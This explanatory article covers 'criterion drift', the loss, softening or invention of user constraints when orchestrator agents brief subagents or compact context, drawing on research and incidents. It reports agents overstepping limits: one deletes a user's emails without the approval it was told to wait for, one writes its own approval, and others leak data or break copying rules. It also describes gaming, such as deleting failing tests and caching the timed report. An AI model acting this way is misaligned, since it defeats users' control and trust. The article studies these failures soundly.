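# How success criteria change when AI agents restate goals for other agents

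## What are success criteria, and how do they reach a subagent?

A success criterion is a condition that finished work, or the way it is done, must meet for the person who requested it to accept it. Examples are "the report must fit on two pages" and "don't phone the client". Anyone who delegates a job has to pass on these conditions, and AI agents now delegate too. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it reads a request, calls a tool such as a file editor or a test runner, reads the result and chooses the next step. When one agent gives part of its job to another, it usually writes a new description of the task, which can change or omit some of the conditions.

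An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, and a subagent is an agent that works on one part and reports back. (Vendors also call the orchestrator the main, root, lead or parent agent.) Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all work this way. In automated code review, a typical case given in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the orchestrator sends one subagent to look for security holes in a proposed change, another to check test coverage, and others to judge style and architecture, then merges their reports. The text the orchestrator writes for each subagent is the brief. Each transfer of work is a handoff, and the whole sequence, from user to orchestrator to subagent and sometimes on to the subagent's own subagents, is a delegation chain. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation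 by default, and OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, sets no fixed limit on depth.

### What a subagent sees

At each step, a model can take into account only what is in its context window, the text it reads before producing the next piece. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe the window as an agent's working memory. Every tool call and result adds to it, and they note that reasoning gets worse well before the window is full because the model's attention spreads over more and more stale material. If the software then cuts off the oldest text, an instruction from the start of the session disappears without warning while it still applies.

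A subagent normally gets a new context window. The programmer Simon Willison describes the coding agent as dispatching a fresh copy of itself with a fresh prompt. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, that copy doesn't see the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. It starts with a system prompt (fixed instructions for that type of agent), the brief, a snapshot of the state of the code repository and, in most cases, the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users keep standing instructions. Anthropic tells developers who build their own agents on the same machinery that the prompt string is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it has to include the file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs. Even when a user addresses a subagent by name, the message goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief from it.

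So it matters where a user puts a rule. Most subagents receive rules from CLAUDE.md files in the user's own words, but two built-in types, Explore and Plan, skip those files. A fresh subagent receives a rule typed into the conversation only if the orchestrator includes it. If Explore or Plan must receive a rule, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking for the delegation, but the orchestrator still writes the brief.

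Cursor also starts its subagents with a clean context and relies on the parent agent to supply what is relevant. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a customer, Nikolay_Kolev, complained that this made multi-agent work unreliable enough to push the team towards other tools. The reply was that the model was doing as instructed. In its tool prompt, Cursor tells the orchestrator to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context", because the subagent has no access to the user's message.

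Some subagents receive more than a brief. Claude Code has forks, subagents that inherit the entire conversation, and by default the orchestrator can currently start one without being asked. In Bob, IBM's coding assistant, a subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation by default, but Bob can pass it along when prior decisions or constraints matter. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* explains that in VS Code this depends on the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI lets the orchestrator set how much history to pass on, and users in a forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, reported that Codex passes on nearly all of it by default. It is therefore roughly true that an ordinary subagent in Claude Code or Cursor sees only its brief, but a fork also has the original wording in its context window, though it may not act on it.

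### An example with six criteria

Take an invented case. A user sends an orchestrator this request:

> Add a data export to the reports page, so that people can download a report as a CSV file. Exporting 100,000 rows must take under 5 seconds. Only administrators may export. All dates in the file must be in UTC. The existing tests must pass unmodified. Add no new dependencies. Ask me before you change the database schema.

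(A CSV file is a plain-text table, UTC is the international reference time, a dependency is an outside software library that the project relies on, and a schema is the layout of the tables in a database.) The orchestrator looks through the code, decides that one subagent can build the whole feature, and writes a brief:

> Build CSV export for the reports page. Add an endpoint that streams the selected report as a file, restrict it to administrators, and write all dates in UTC. It needs to stay fast on large reports, so tune the queries and tables if you have to. Prefer the libraries already in the project. Make sure the test suite passes, then report back with a list of the files you changed.

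It reads like a competent piece of delegation. To see what has happened to the six criteria, it helps to take one apart first.

The speed criterion has a condition (the export finishes quickly), a threshold (5 seconds) and a scope (exports of 100,000 rows). The word "must" makes it binding, so whether the user accepts the work depends on it. It also needs a method of checking, which the user didn't specify, and tests on a developer's laptop and on the live server could give different results. Finally, a criterion can have exceptions. The speed criterion has none, but the schema rule forbids all changes except those the user has approved.

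A criterion's binding force is the easiest part of it to lose without noticing. "Add no new dependencies" and "prefer the libraries already in the project" both discourage new dependencies, but only the first forbids them.

The six criteria also differ in kind. Speed, access and time zone are conditions on the product, and anyone can check them by running the finished export. The ban on dependencies and the duty to ask are side constraints, which limit how the agent works without changing what it has to produce. The test criterion includes both kinds, because passing the tests is a condition on the product and leaving them unedited is a side constraint. Side constraints are harder to verify afterwards. A reviewer can find a new library or an edited test by comparing the code before and after, but needs a record of the work to tell whether the agent asked before it altered a table.

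### Criterion drift

Criterion drift is an unauthorised change in a success criterion, or in how binding it is, between the original request and the agent that acts on it. In a brief, a criterion is either preserved, weakened or absent. It is preserved if the brief requires what the request required, even if the wording differs. It is weakened if the brief still refers to it but work could satisfy the brief and fail the request. It is absent if nothing in the brief expresses it.

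| In the request | Kind | In the brief | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | product | "stay fast on large reports" | weakened |
| Administrators only | product | "restrict it to administrators" | preserved |
| Dates in UTC | product | "write all dates in UTC" | preserved |
| Existing tests pass unmodified | product and work | "make sure the test suite passes" | weakened |
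| No new dependencies | side constraint | "prefer the libraries already in the project" | weakened |
| Ask before changing the schema | side constraint | nothing | absent |

A subagent could delete a failing test, install a library and add a column to a table, and still have done everything the brief asked. The brief's wording even encourages adding the column. The goal, a CSV export on the reports page, is unchanged in the brief, and most of what was lost or altered was the limits on how to do the work. This brief is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

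A criterion has to reach only the agents whose work could break it, so not every omission is drift. If the orchestrator had given a second subagent just the job of writing the help text, it could have left the schema rule out of that brief without harm, because that agent would have had no reason to touch the database.

The closest idea in the research literature is constraint drift. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, a position paper from May 2026 by Li, Ma and colleagues, uses the term for a safety rule's loss of "operational force" while a system of agents works. In the paper's account, a rule has that force when it is available at the moment of action, it is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, the system can check it against the action's real effect, and an auditor can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. The running example is a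 coding assistant told not to expose access keys, send private code outside, edit the live configuration, bypass tests or delete files outside one module. The assistant could delete a failing test along the way and still produce a patch that works and a final message that looks compliant.

The paper sorts such failures into five overlapping modes by where the rule fails: memory, authority, information flow, accountability, and the pressure to succeed at the task. Memory and authority failures are the most relevant to briefs. A memory failure turns "do not delete outside auth" into "clean up irrelevant files", and an authority failure turns permission to inspect into permission to edit. Criterion drift is narrower than constraint drift because it covers only what changes between the request and the agent that acts, but broader because it includes everyday product conditions unrelated to safety,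 such as the 5 seconds.

Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. Sensitive data appeared in the final output of 27.2% of the runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output cut the first figure to 2.9% but did not change the second. Also checking every message and every write to shared memory reduced leakage inside the system to 4.6%. These results are a good reason not to judge agents by their final answer alone. They are weaker evidence of drift, because the replay does not show whether the agents leaked data after a rule had changed on its way to them or while ignoring a rule they had received intact. It also can't show how the agents would have continued after a message was blocked.

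Li and colleagues propose keeping each rule as a signed record outside the conversation, with a test that a program can run, a scope, a priority, an expiry date and a version number. The last three are useful additions to the parts of a criterion listed above, since they settle which rule wins a conflict, when a rule lapses and which wording is current. Many instructions won't fit this form. "Be careful with this data", for example, has no clear condition or threshold. They accept this and would formalise a rule only where it decides whether a critical action may go ahead.

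Several other things can look like criterion drift from outside. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flawed measure of success, for instance by storing a ready-made copy of the one report that the speed test uses. It can do this even if its brief is perfect. In goal misgeneralisation, training has left the model pursuing the wrong goal, which can happen without a handoff. The user may also change the criterion, for instance by writing halfway through the task that 10 seconds will do. That isn't drift, because the user is entitled to make the change, but it would be drift if a subagent kept working to the old figure.

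### Why delegation creates the problem

Success criteria can fail to reach a subagent even when the orchestrator is careful. Vendors recommend subagents largely because they keep context windows short. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on delegation in Codex, describes "context pollution", where useful information gets buried under logs and exploration notes, and "context rot", where performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. It advises keeping the main agent on requirements and decisions and moving the noisy work elsewhere. This protects the criteria in the orchestrator's window, but the subagent starts without them unless the brief includes them.

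Sending the whole conversation instead gives up much of the benefit of delegation. It is also expensive. The user who started the Codex forum thread compared two similarly configured machines, one running 360 subagents from a long session and the other running 352 from a new one. The first used 2.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). One user's comparison is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but it is unsurprising that the long session used more.

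The benefit of delegation isn't guaranteed either. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared delegation with a single agent on 166 office-type tasks, using eight models. Delegation generally cost more. Most of the six open-source models solved more tasks and needed fewer steps with it, but the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved fewer and needed more steps. The researchers judged that 77 of the tasks needed no subagent. The benchmark measures whether the work succeeded and whether the orchestrator delegated sensibly, but not whether the briefs kept the user's conditions.

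A brief has to be short to be worth writing, so the orchestrator must choose what to include. Anthropic has observed in practice that when findings pass from one subagent to another through the orchestrator, critical details "are often lost or summarized away" after several handoffs, though it gives no figures. Instructions passed down to a subagent have a further problem because the orchestrator selects them before the work begins. In the export example, the schema rule looks irrelevant at first, since downloading a report only reads from the database. It becomes relevant an hour later, when the query turns out to be slow and an extra column would fix it. By then, the subagent is the only agent in a position to ask about the rule, but it has never seen it.

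## In what ways does a restated criterion change?

The brief in the export example left out one criterion and weakened three others. A restatement can also go wrong in other ways. The wording in the third column below is invented, but an orchestrator could plausibly use any of it in a brief for the same job.

| Change | The user's criterion | In the brief | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Ask before changing the schema | nothing | The subagent adds a column without asking |
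| Softened force | No new dependencies | "Ideally, add no new dependencies" | It installs a library to save time |
| Relaxed threshold | 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | "100,000 rows in well under a minute" | A 30-second export passes |
| Lost exception | Ask before changing the schema | "Do not change the schema" | It never proposes a change the user would have approved |
| Narrowed scope | All dates in UTC | "Write the creation date in UTC" | Other dates stay in local time |
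| Widened scope | Only administrators may export | "Restrict the reports page to administrators" | Other staff can't read their reports |
| Lost method of checking | Existing tests pass unmodified | "Don't break existing features" | It looks over the code and runs no tests |
| Easier proxy | 100,000 rows in under 5 seconds | "The sample report must export in under 5 seconds" | Nobody times a large report |
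| Treated as already met | Ask before changing the schema | "The user is fine with schema changes" | It has no reason to ask |
| Invented detail | none | "Separate the columns with semicolons" | Other software misreads the file |

One phrase can combine several of these changes. "It needs to stay fast on large reports", from the original brief, drops the threshold, makes the scope vague and gives the subagent nothing to measure.

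A lost exception or a widened scope can make the brief stricter than the request. Suppose the user says "ask me first" about schema changes, and the brief says "Do not change the schema". A subagent that obeys the brief may deliver a slow export when the user would gladly have approved an extra column. This is still criterion drift, even though the restatement seems safe, because the user never ruled out schema changes.

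Treating a condition as already met is probably worse than leaving it out. A subagent that has never seen the schema rule might still ask out of caution, but one that reads that the user has agreed has a reason to go ahead.

The closest thing to a count by type comes from an advertising experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). An engineer agent interpreted a technical product report, a second agent wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polished it. Only the first saw the report. Over 15 runs on five products, the researchers classified 61 changes of meaning: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. Their grading scale includes an example of a lost limit, in which waterproofing meant only for pools becomes "beach-ready". Advertising invites exaggeration, so a coding brief would probably contain less of it.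 More plausibly, omissions outnumber fabrications elsewhere too.

Language models also tend to widen scope when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity such as "75%", moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Warning against inaccuracy in the prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. These models are old now, and scientific findings aren't instructions, but the dropped qualifiers are the same sort of words that set the scope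 of a criterion.

### Requirements that stay visible but stop binding

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues studied softened force using blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid certain actions until someone resolves them. The schema rule in the export example creates a blocker whenever the subagent plans to add a new column that the user hasn't yet agreed to.

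In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker. A second model call then wrote the handoff, which contained some text, a recommended action and a few status fields. Finally, an executor chose from a fixed list of actions. It could see the goal and the handoff, but not the full policy record that established the blocker. In the paper's example, the reviewer finds that a vendor summary can't leave the company because security approval is missing. In the handoff, the approval becomes "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

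To measure what the handoff kept, the researchers described each blocker by four fields, written *z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*):

- *s* is the stop status, meaning that the action is forbidden for now. In the export example, the subagent may not change the schema yet.
- *q* is the prerequisite that would lift the ban, here the user's approval.
- *o* is the owner, the person or role with authority to resolve the matter, here the user.
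- *f* is the fallback, what the agent may do in the meantime, such as send the question and carry on with the existing tables.

A handoff counted as preserving the blocker if it still made the forbidden action depend on the prerequisite. It counted as deactivating the blocker if it left out a field that mattered for action, or presented the blocker as a caveat or something to check later. The researchers separately recorded whether the executor then chose a forbidden action.

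The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in all of them, so any loss came afterwards. In the control episodes the handoff carried the blocker forward directly. In the others, the researchers set up the handoff in a way they expected to weaken it. These are some of the results:

| Handoff | How it treated the blocker | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
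|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | carried it forward directly | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | left the missing approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | summarised it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | mentioned it amid repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
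| Precedent substitution | set it beside a similar earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Schema-preserving compression | summarised it in a format meant to keep the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The paper's examples suggest why. Under ownership deferral, a note in memory could be mistaken for authorisation while no one in particular was responsible for getting approval, which comes close to treating the condition as already met. Compression more often only removed information. It lost the owner in 88.9% of handoffs and the stop status in 86.1%, but the fallback in only 54.2%, so many executors still had a safe option.

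Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability (the information is still in the handoff) from operational preservation (it still determines what the next agent may do). If the export brief said "the user likes to hear about schema changes", a subagent could repeat that sentence accurately and still add the column. A reviewer who searched the brief for "schema" would find it and might conclude that the rule had survived. A better test is to ask which actions the brief still allows. If it allows an action that the criterion was meant to rule out, the criterion is no longer binding, even if the brief mentions it prominently.

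The researchers also tried repairing 64 handoffs, nearly all of them with a deactivated blocker, and ran each through two executors. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The stop status mattered most. When the researchers restored the other three fields but not the stop status, recognition reached only 40.6% and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. Omitting any one of the other fields led to no forbidden actions.

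In a separate comparison with freshly written handoffs, the stop label alone ("do not send") cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while the prerequisite alone ("approval is missing") cut them only to 73.4%. This result is partly due to the design, because the researchers had told the executor to take the fallback when it met an explicit blocker and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An agent with more freedom to interpret its brief might have stopped on learning that approval was missing.

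The rate of forbidden actions also fell from 85.2% to 1.6% when the researchers left the handoff unchanged and asked the executor to check for authorisation first. But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker, so a good outcome doesn't show that a handoff is sound, and another agent that read these handoffs without the extra instruction would be no safer.

These rates don't measure how often an orchestrator deactivates a blocker in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. The researchers chose conditions likely to weaken the blocker and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative. The "multihop" chain was simulated in a single model response that contained all the intermediate stages and the final handoff. A follow-up in AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for building agent systems, found similar losses with separate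 agents, but it had only eight episodes per condition in each framework.

The choice of model also made a large difference. With all conditions pooled, the deactivation rate ranged from 16.2% for one Qwen model to 70.4% for one configuration of DS-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in 216 episodes. In a second panel, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated only 2.9% of blockers. The measurement looks fairly reliable. Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing the condition, and their majority agreed with the automatic checker 93% of the time on whether the blocker still restricted action. Agreement was only 65% on whether the owner had survived, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

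The experiment is therefore good evidence that a requirement can lose its effect while still visible to the agent, and that restating it as a prohibition can restore that effect. It doesn't establish how serious this problem is for users of current coding tools.

### Invented detail

An orchestrator has to add something to a brief, even if only file paths and its findings so far. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these additions are wrong. They didn't steer the orchestrator towards a bad brief, so the errors they found arose spontaneously.

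Their tasks were simple web searches: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each request named one or more items that an agent could look up separately. The researchers compared four set-ups. In the first, the model answered from memory, and in the second, a single agent had web search. In forced delegation, an orchestrator without search had to send each item to a subagent with search. In optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer an item itself. They ran all four with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, using the same model as orchestrator and subagent.

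They also split the facts by whether they dated from before or after the models' knowledge cutoff, the point at which a model's training data ends. The averages for accuracy were:

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts. Both forms of delegation did much worse than the single agent on newer facts, even though every set-up except the first could use the same search tool.

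The briefs for the book questions help explain the gap. GPT-5 often added the kind of work it thought it was looking for. Under forced delegation, 93% of these additions were correct for books published before the cutoff, compared with 6% for books published after it. One brief described *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, as "the most notable film or short film" of that title. The right book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913 and the orchestrator accepted it. Another brief described *The Night We Met*, also a 2026 book, as a song by Lord Huron. The subagent followed the brief and correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, so the user got a wrong answer.

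In these cases the orchestrator changed the goal itself, whereas usually the goal survives and the limits disappear. A user who asked for the year of a book got the year of a song, and an orchestrator with the same false belief would see nothing wrong in the subagent's reply. A single agent makes such mistakes too, but less often on these questions (63% of GPT-5's additions were still correct after the cutoff), and it can see both its own assumption and the search results that contradict it.

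Bad briefs were only one cause of the lower accuracy. Subagents often hit blocked web pages, and the orchestrator learned of this only if they reported it. On items with blocked pages, single agents got about 73% right, against 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Agents also repeated searches with trivial rewording, and orchestrators sometimes sent a task out again after receiving a correct answer. GPT-5's largest drop was on the growth-rate questions, from 0.89 to 0.35 under forced delegation. The request already gave the country and year, so blocked pages are a more likely cause of that drop than a misread title. When the researchers told subagents to report such failures, GPT-5 recovered only to 0.44, and gpt-oss-120b got worse.

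Added detail can help, so banning it wouldn't be a good fix. In one brief, the orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of the book *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right one. But correct and incorrect additions look alike to the subagent. An orchestrator could mark which details it assumed and which the user wrote, but the study didn't test this.

### Why criteria change

Invented detail has a tested cause. The orchestrator fills gaps from memory, and its additions are wrong far more often when the subject is newer than its training data. The reasons criteria disappear or soften are harder to identify.

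Restated goals may lose criteria because they are kept short. In their benchmark, Ding and colleagues instruct the orchestrator to include explicit constraints and acceptance criteria in each brief, but also to keep it concise, "direct, not verbose". These demands conflict when there are many constraints. Some evidence comes from compaction, in which a summary replaces an agent's earlier context so that it can continue working. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthened the input from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same size but kept fewer of the user's side constraints. This could be because the summaries had too little room, or because a single sentence is harder to pick out of a longer text.

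Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a short text can keep a blocker if the format has a field for it. Field-preserving compression deactivated 27.8% of blockers, while multihop compression deactivated 97.2%. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of length, though, because they changed the number of steps, the format and the framing together across five increasingly lossy procedures.

A brief can also fall short because its writer hasn't yet worked out what matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays eight lives in an unfamiliar world and keeps its whole history with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history didn't pass through the note. The loss was absent in worlds that the model learned within two lives and largest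 in those it could learn only slowly, which suggests that the character limit wasn't the whole problem. An orchestrator doesn't have to discover a user's criteria, since they arrive in words it could copy, but it does have to judge which of them the subagent will need. In the export example, it misjudged the schema rule because it hadn't yet worked out what mattered.

Several researchers suspect that summaries favour progress and next steps over limits. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the compaction instructions of 29 agent systems or components and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. Such requests can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 29 also include a request for the user's goals or constraints. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, explicitly asked the model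 for constraints that should persist, and it still dropped rules. They hypothesise that a model keeps what is necessary to continue the task, and that the rules are necessary only to continue it *correctly*, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed at side constraints, which helped but still left retention below 40% on long chat transcripts.

Min and Chen have the best evidence that next steps in a summary can do harm. They traced 35 failed runs of an agent that worked with simulated apps, and in 29 of them the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. In 15 runs, the entry had rewritten a constraint. For instance, one user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it found, including those the friend hadn't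 asked for. Another five runs failed because the summary added a deliverable that the user hadn't requested. In one, the user wanted a refund, the summary added a step to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted an answer that the task didn't call for.

In these runs, the user's original instruction stayed in the context window word for word throughout, but the agent still followed the rewritten version, a conflicting to-do item that was more specific and more recent.

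Min and Chen then deleted summary entries that had no source in the agent's observations or the previous summary. The agent's reliability, measured by tasks solved on all three attempts, improved by 2.1% to 8.9%. This supports the part of the explanation that says unsupported plans and interpretations do harm, but it doesn't show that limits go missing because next steps crowd them out. Their finding that 67.7% of open to-do items had no source overstates the problem, because they didn't count the user's instruction as a source, so an item that correctly restated the task could be counted as unsupported. These results also concern summaries that an agent writes for itself, which may differ from briefs that it writes for others.

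The remaining candidate cause is pressure to finish, which Sun and colleagues tested directly. When a deadline came before the blocker, 34.2% of handoffs deactivated it, and an existing plan raised this to 65.3%. No controls deactivated it, but they carried the blocker forward directly, so the comparison mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of rewriting. Their series of compression procedures partly separates the two. A two-step summary without the delivery-focused framing deactivated the blocker in all 48 episodes, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of them. With that framing and a third step, the executor did so in 83.3%. Pressure to finish may make the problem worse, but the problem also occurs without it.

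Breaking a rule could also lead an agent to leave it out of a summary. Salle and colleagues gave agents the job of rebuilding a program without copying it or using the internet. The agents that broke these rules started before the first compaction, so a summary that omitted the rules can't have been the cause. The researchers point out that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. If so, some rules are missing from summaries because the agent had already broken them, and the same could be true of a brief that an orchestrator writes halfway through a job.

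## Which criteria survive when instructions are summarised?

Most available counts of lost criteria come from compaction rather than from briefs. Compaction happens within one agent, but it is much like an orchestrator writing a brief. The model condenses a long text that includes the user's conditions, and whoever works next sees only the short version.

### How compaction works

When an agent's context passes a set length, which Salle and colleagues put at 90–95% of the context window in most tools, the harness asks a model to summarise it. This is normally the model already doing the work. The harness then opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on. Some harnesses also keep the last few messages. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the compaction discarded.

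In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues measured an average compression ratio of 182 to 1, with 100,000 tokens of history reduced to a few hundred. They used two summarising prompts. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to include anything helpful, such as the current state and next steps. The prompt from Pi, which the open-source agent framework OpenClaw uses, has a fixed template with a section for the user's constraints and preferences. It also describes the summary's reader as another model, so the summary is close to a brief for another agent.

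There is some evidence that a bad summary leads agents to break rules whichever model reads it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then compacted the session and asked for something that would break the rule. Each of three models wrote summaries and acted on those written by all three. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs with its own summaries, but in 8 of 15 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 14 of 15 runs with its own summaries and in 2 of 15 with GLM's. The model reading the summary had some influence too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in only 5 of 15 runs with DeepSeek's summaries.

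Loss rates from compaction could overstate drift in briefs. A brief for a subtask can rightly omit some criteria, but a compaction summary has to serve the whole job, so it should include every criterion still in force. Orchestrators also often write their briefs early, when the user's request is recent and the context is short. An orchestrator that writes a bad brief may still have the user's words and could notice the mistake, but an agent working from a bad compaction summary may have no copy of them in its context.

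### The rule that vanished from an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions from an inbox of 460 emails, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool. The inbox exceeded their 100,000-token limit, so every session went through one compaction. Afterwards a script told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

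In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the script's first message after compaction repeated the rule, the number fell to 13. The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

The rule survived in the summaries used in 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those 25 sessions ended in deletions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which removed the part of the limit expressed by the verb "suggest".

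Repeating the rule helped, but 13 failures remained. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

### How much survives in controlled tests

Wang and colleagues then took 15 side constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and inserted them one at a time into long recorded histories, 50 each of chat, tool use and online research. By default, the constraint appeared in the user's first message and began with "For the rest of this session". GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still stated the constraint, and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries they both labelled.

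| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini worked on histories of 220,000 tokens and the other models on histories of 100,000. The headline figure of 17% retention is a simple average of these results and those of two cruder methods, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes words by formula. Those two methods retained almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. Neither average describes a typical case, since the results run from 0% to 98%.

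The chat results are the worst, but the chat histories were also the least natural. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so the summariser had to treat a rule from the first conversation as still applying to all the rest. The tool-use histories combined only about seven recordings each, and most of the research histories were single sessions.

The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, together with recordings of coding agents resolving those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Yet when given a two-option question after compaction, the model chose the compliant answer 80–86% of the time, even with the word-deleting method, which kept only 0.8% of the constraints. Many of these constraints probably asked for what the model would have done anyway, or had already shaped the work that the summary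 described.

### From retention to behaviour

To separate the effect of a constraint from a model's ordinary habits, Wang and colleagues define *effective retention*:

*ER* = (*a* − *b*) / (*u* − *b*)

Here *a* is the rate of compliant answers after compaction, *b* is the rate when the model reads the full history without the constraint, and *u* is the rate when the constraint appears directly between the summary and the question. A value of 0 means the constraint has lost all its effect, and 1 means it has kept all of it.

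For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on the tool-use histories, *a* was 60.7%, *b* was 46.1% and *u* was 98.4%. This gives (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. The summaries had retained 36.3% of the constraints, so keeping a constraint in the text was not quite the same as keeping its effect.

Compaction accounts for only part of the missing 72%, because the constraint had already lost much of its effect before it was summarised. When the model read the full 100,000-token history, with the constraint in its original place near the start, it complied only 65.1% of the time, or about 36% on the same scale.

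But multiple-choice questions may understate the damage from compaction. In a smaller test with six of the constraints, the model could write freely and call tools. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and 99.7% when the constraint appeared after the summary. These rates exclude answers that the judge couldn't classify.

### What makes a constraint more likely to survive

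Length had a large effect. Wang and colleagues found retention of up to about 90% on tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens. If the same holds for briefs, one that an orchestrator writes at the start of a session should lose much less than one it writes after hours of work.

A constraint's position also affects whether it survives. In tool-use histories of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of the constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the length of the history raised the figure for the first message to 59% but barely changed the figure for the last. The researchers infer that a constraint survives better the closer it is to the instruction to summarise. Users tend to state their conditions at the beginning, where constraints were least likely to survive in this test.

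The benefit of repeating a constraint in several messages rose quickly at first but levelled off by about 30 repetitions. Firmer wording also had a limited effect. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints, 18.5% of those that began "For the rest of this session", 22.0% of those introduced as important, and 24.1% of those with both openings. Rules about how to reach an answer, such as always searching the web first, were kept least often on average. Preferences between equally good answers tended to be kept most often, but even the best open-weight set-up lost nearly two-thirds of them.

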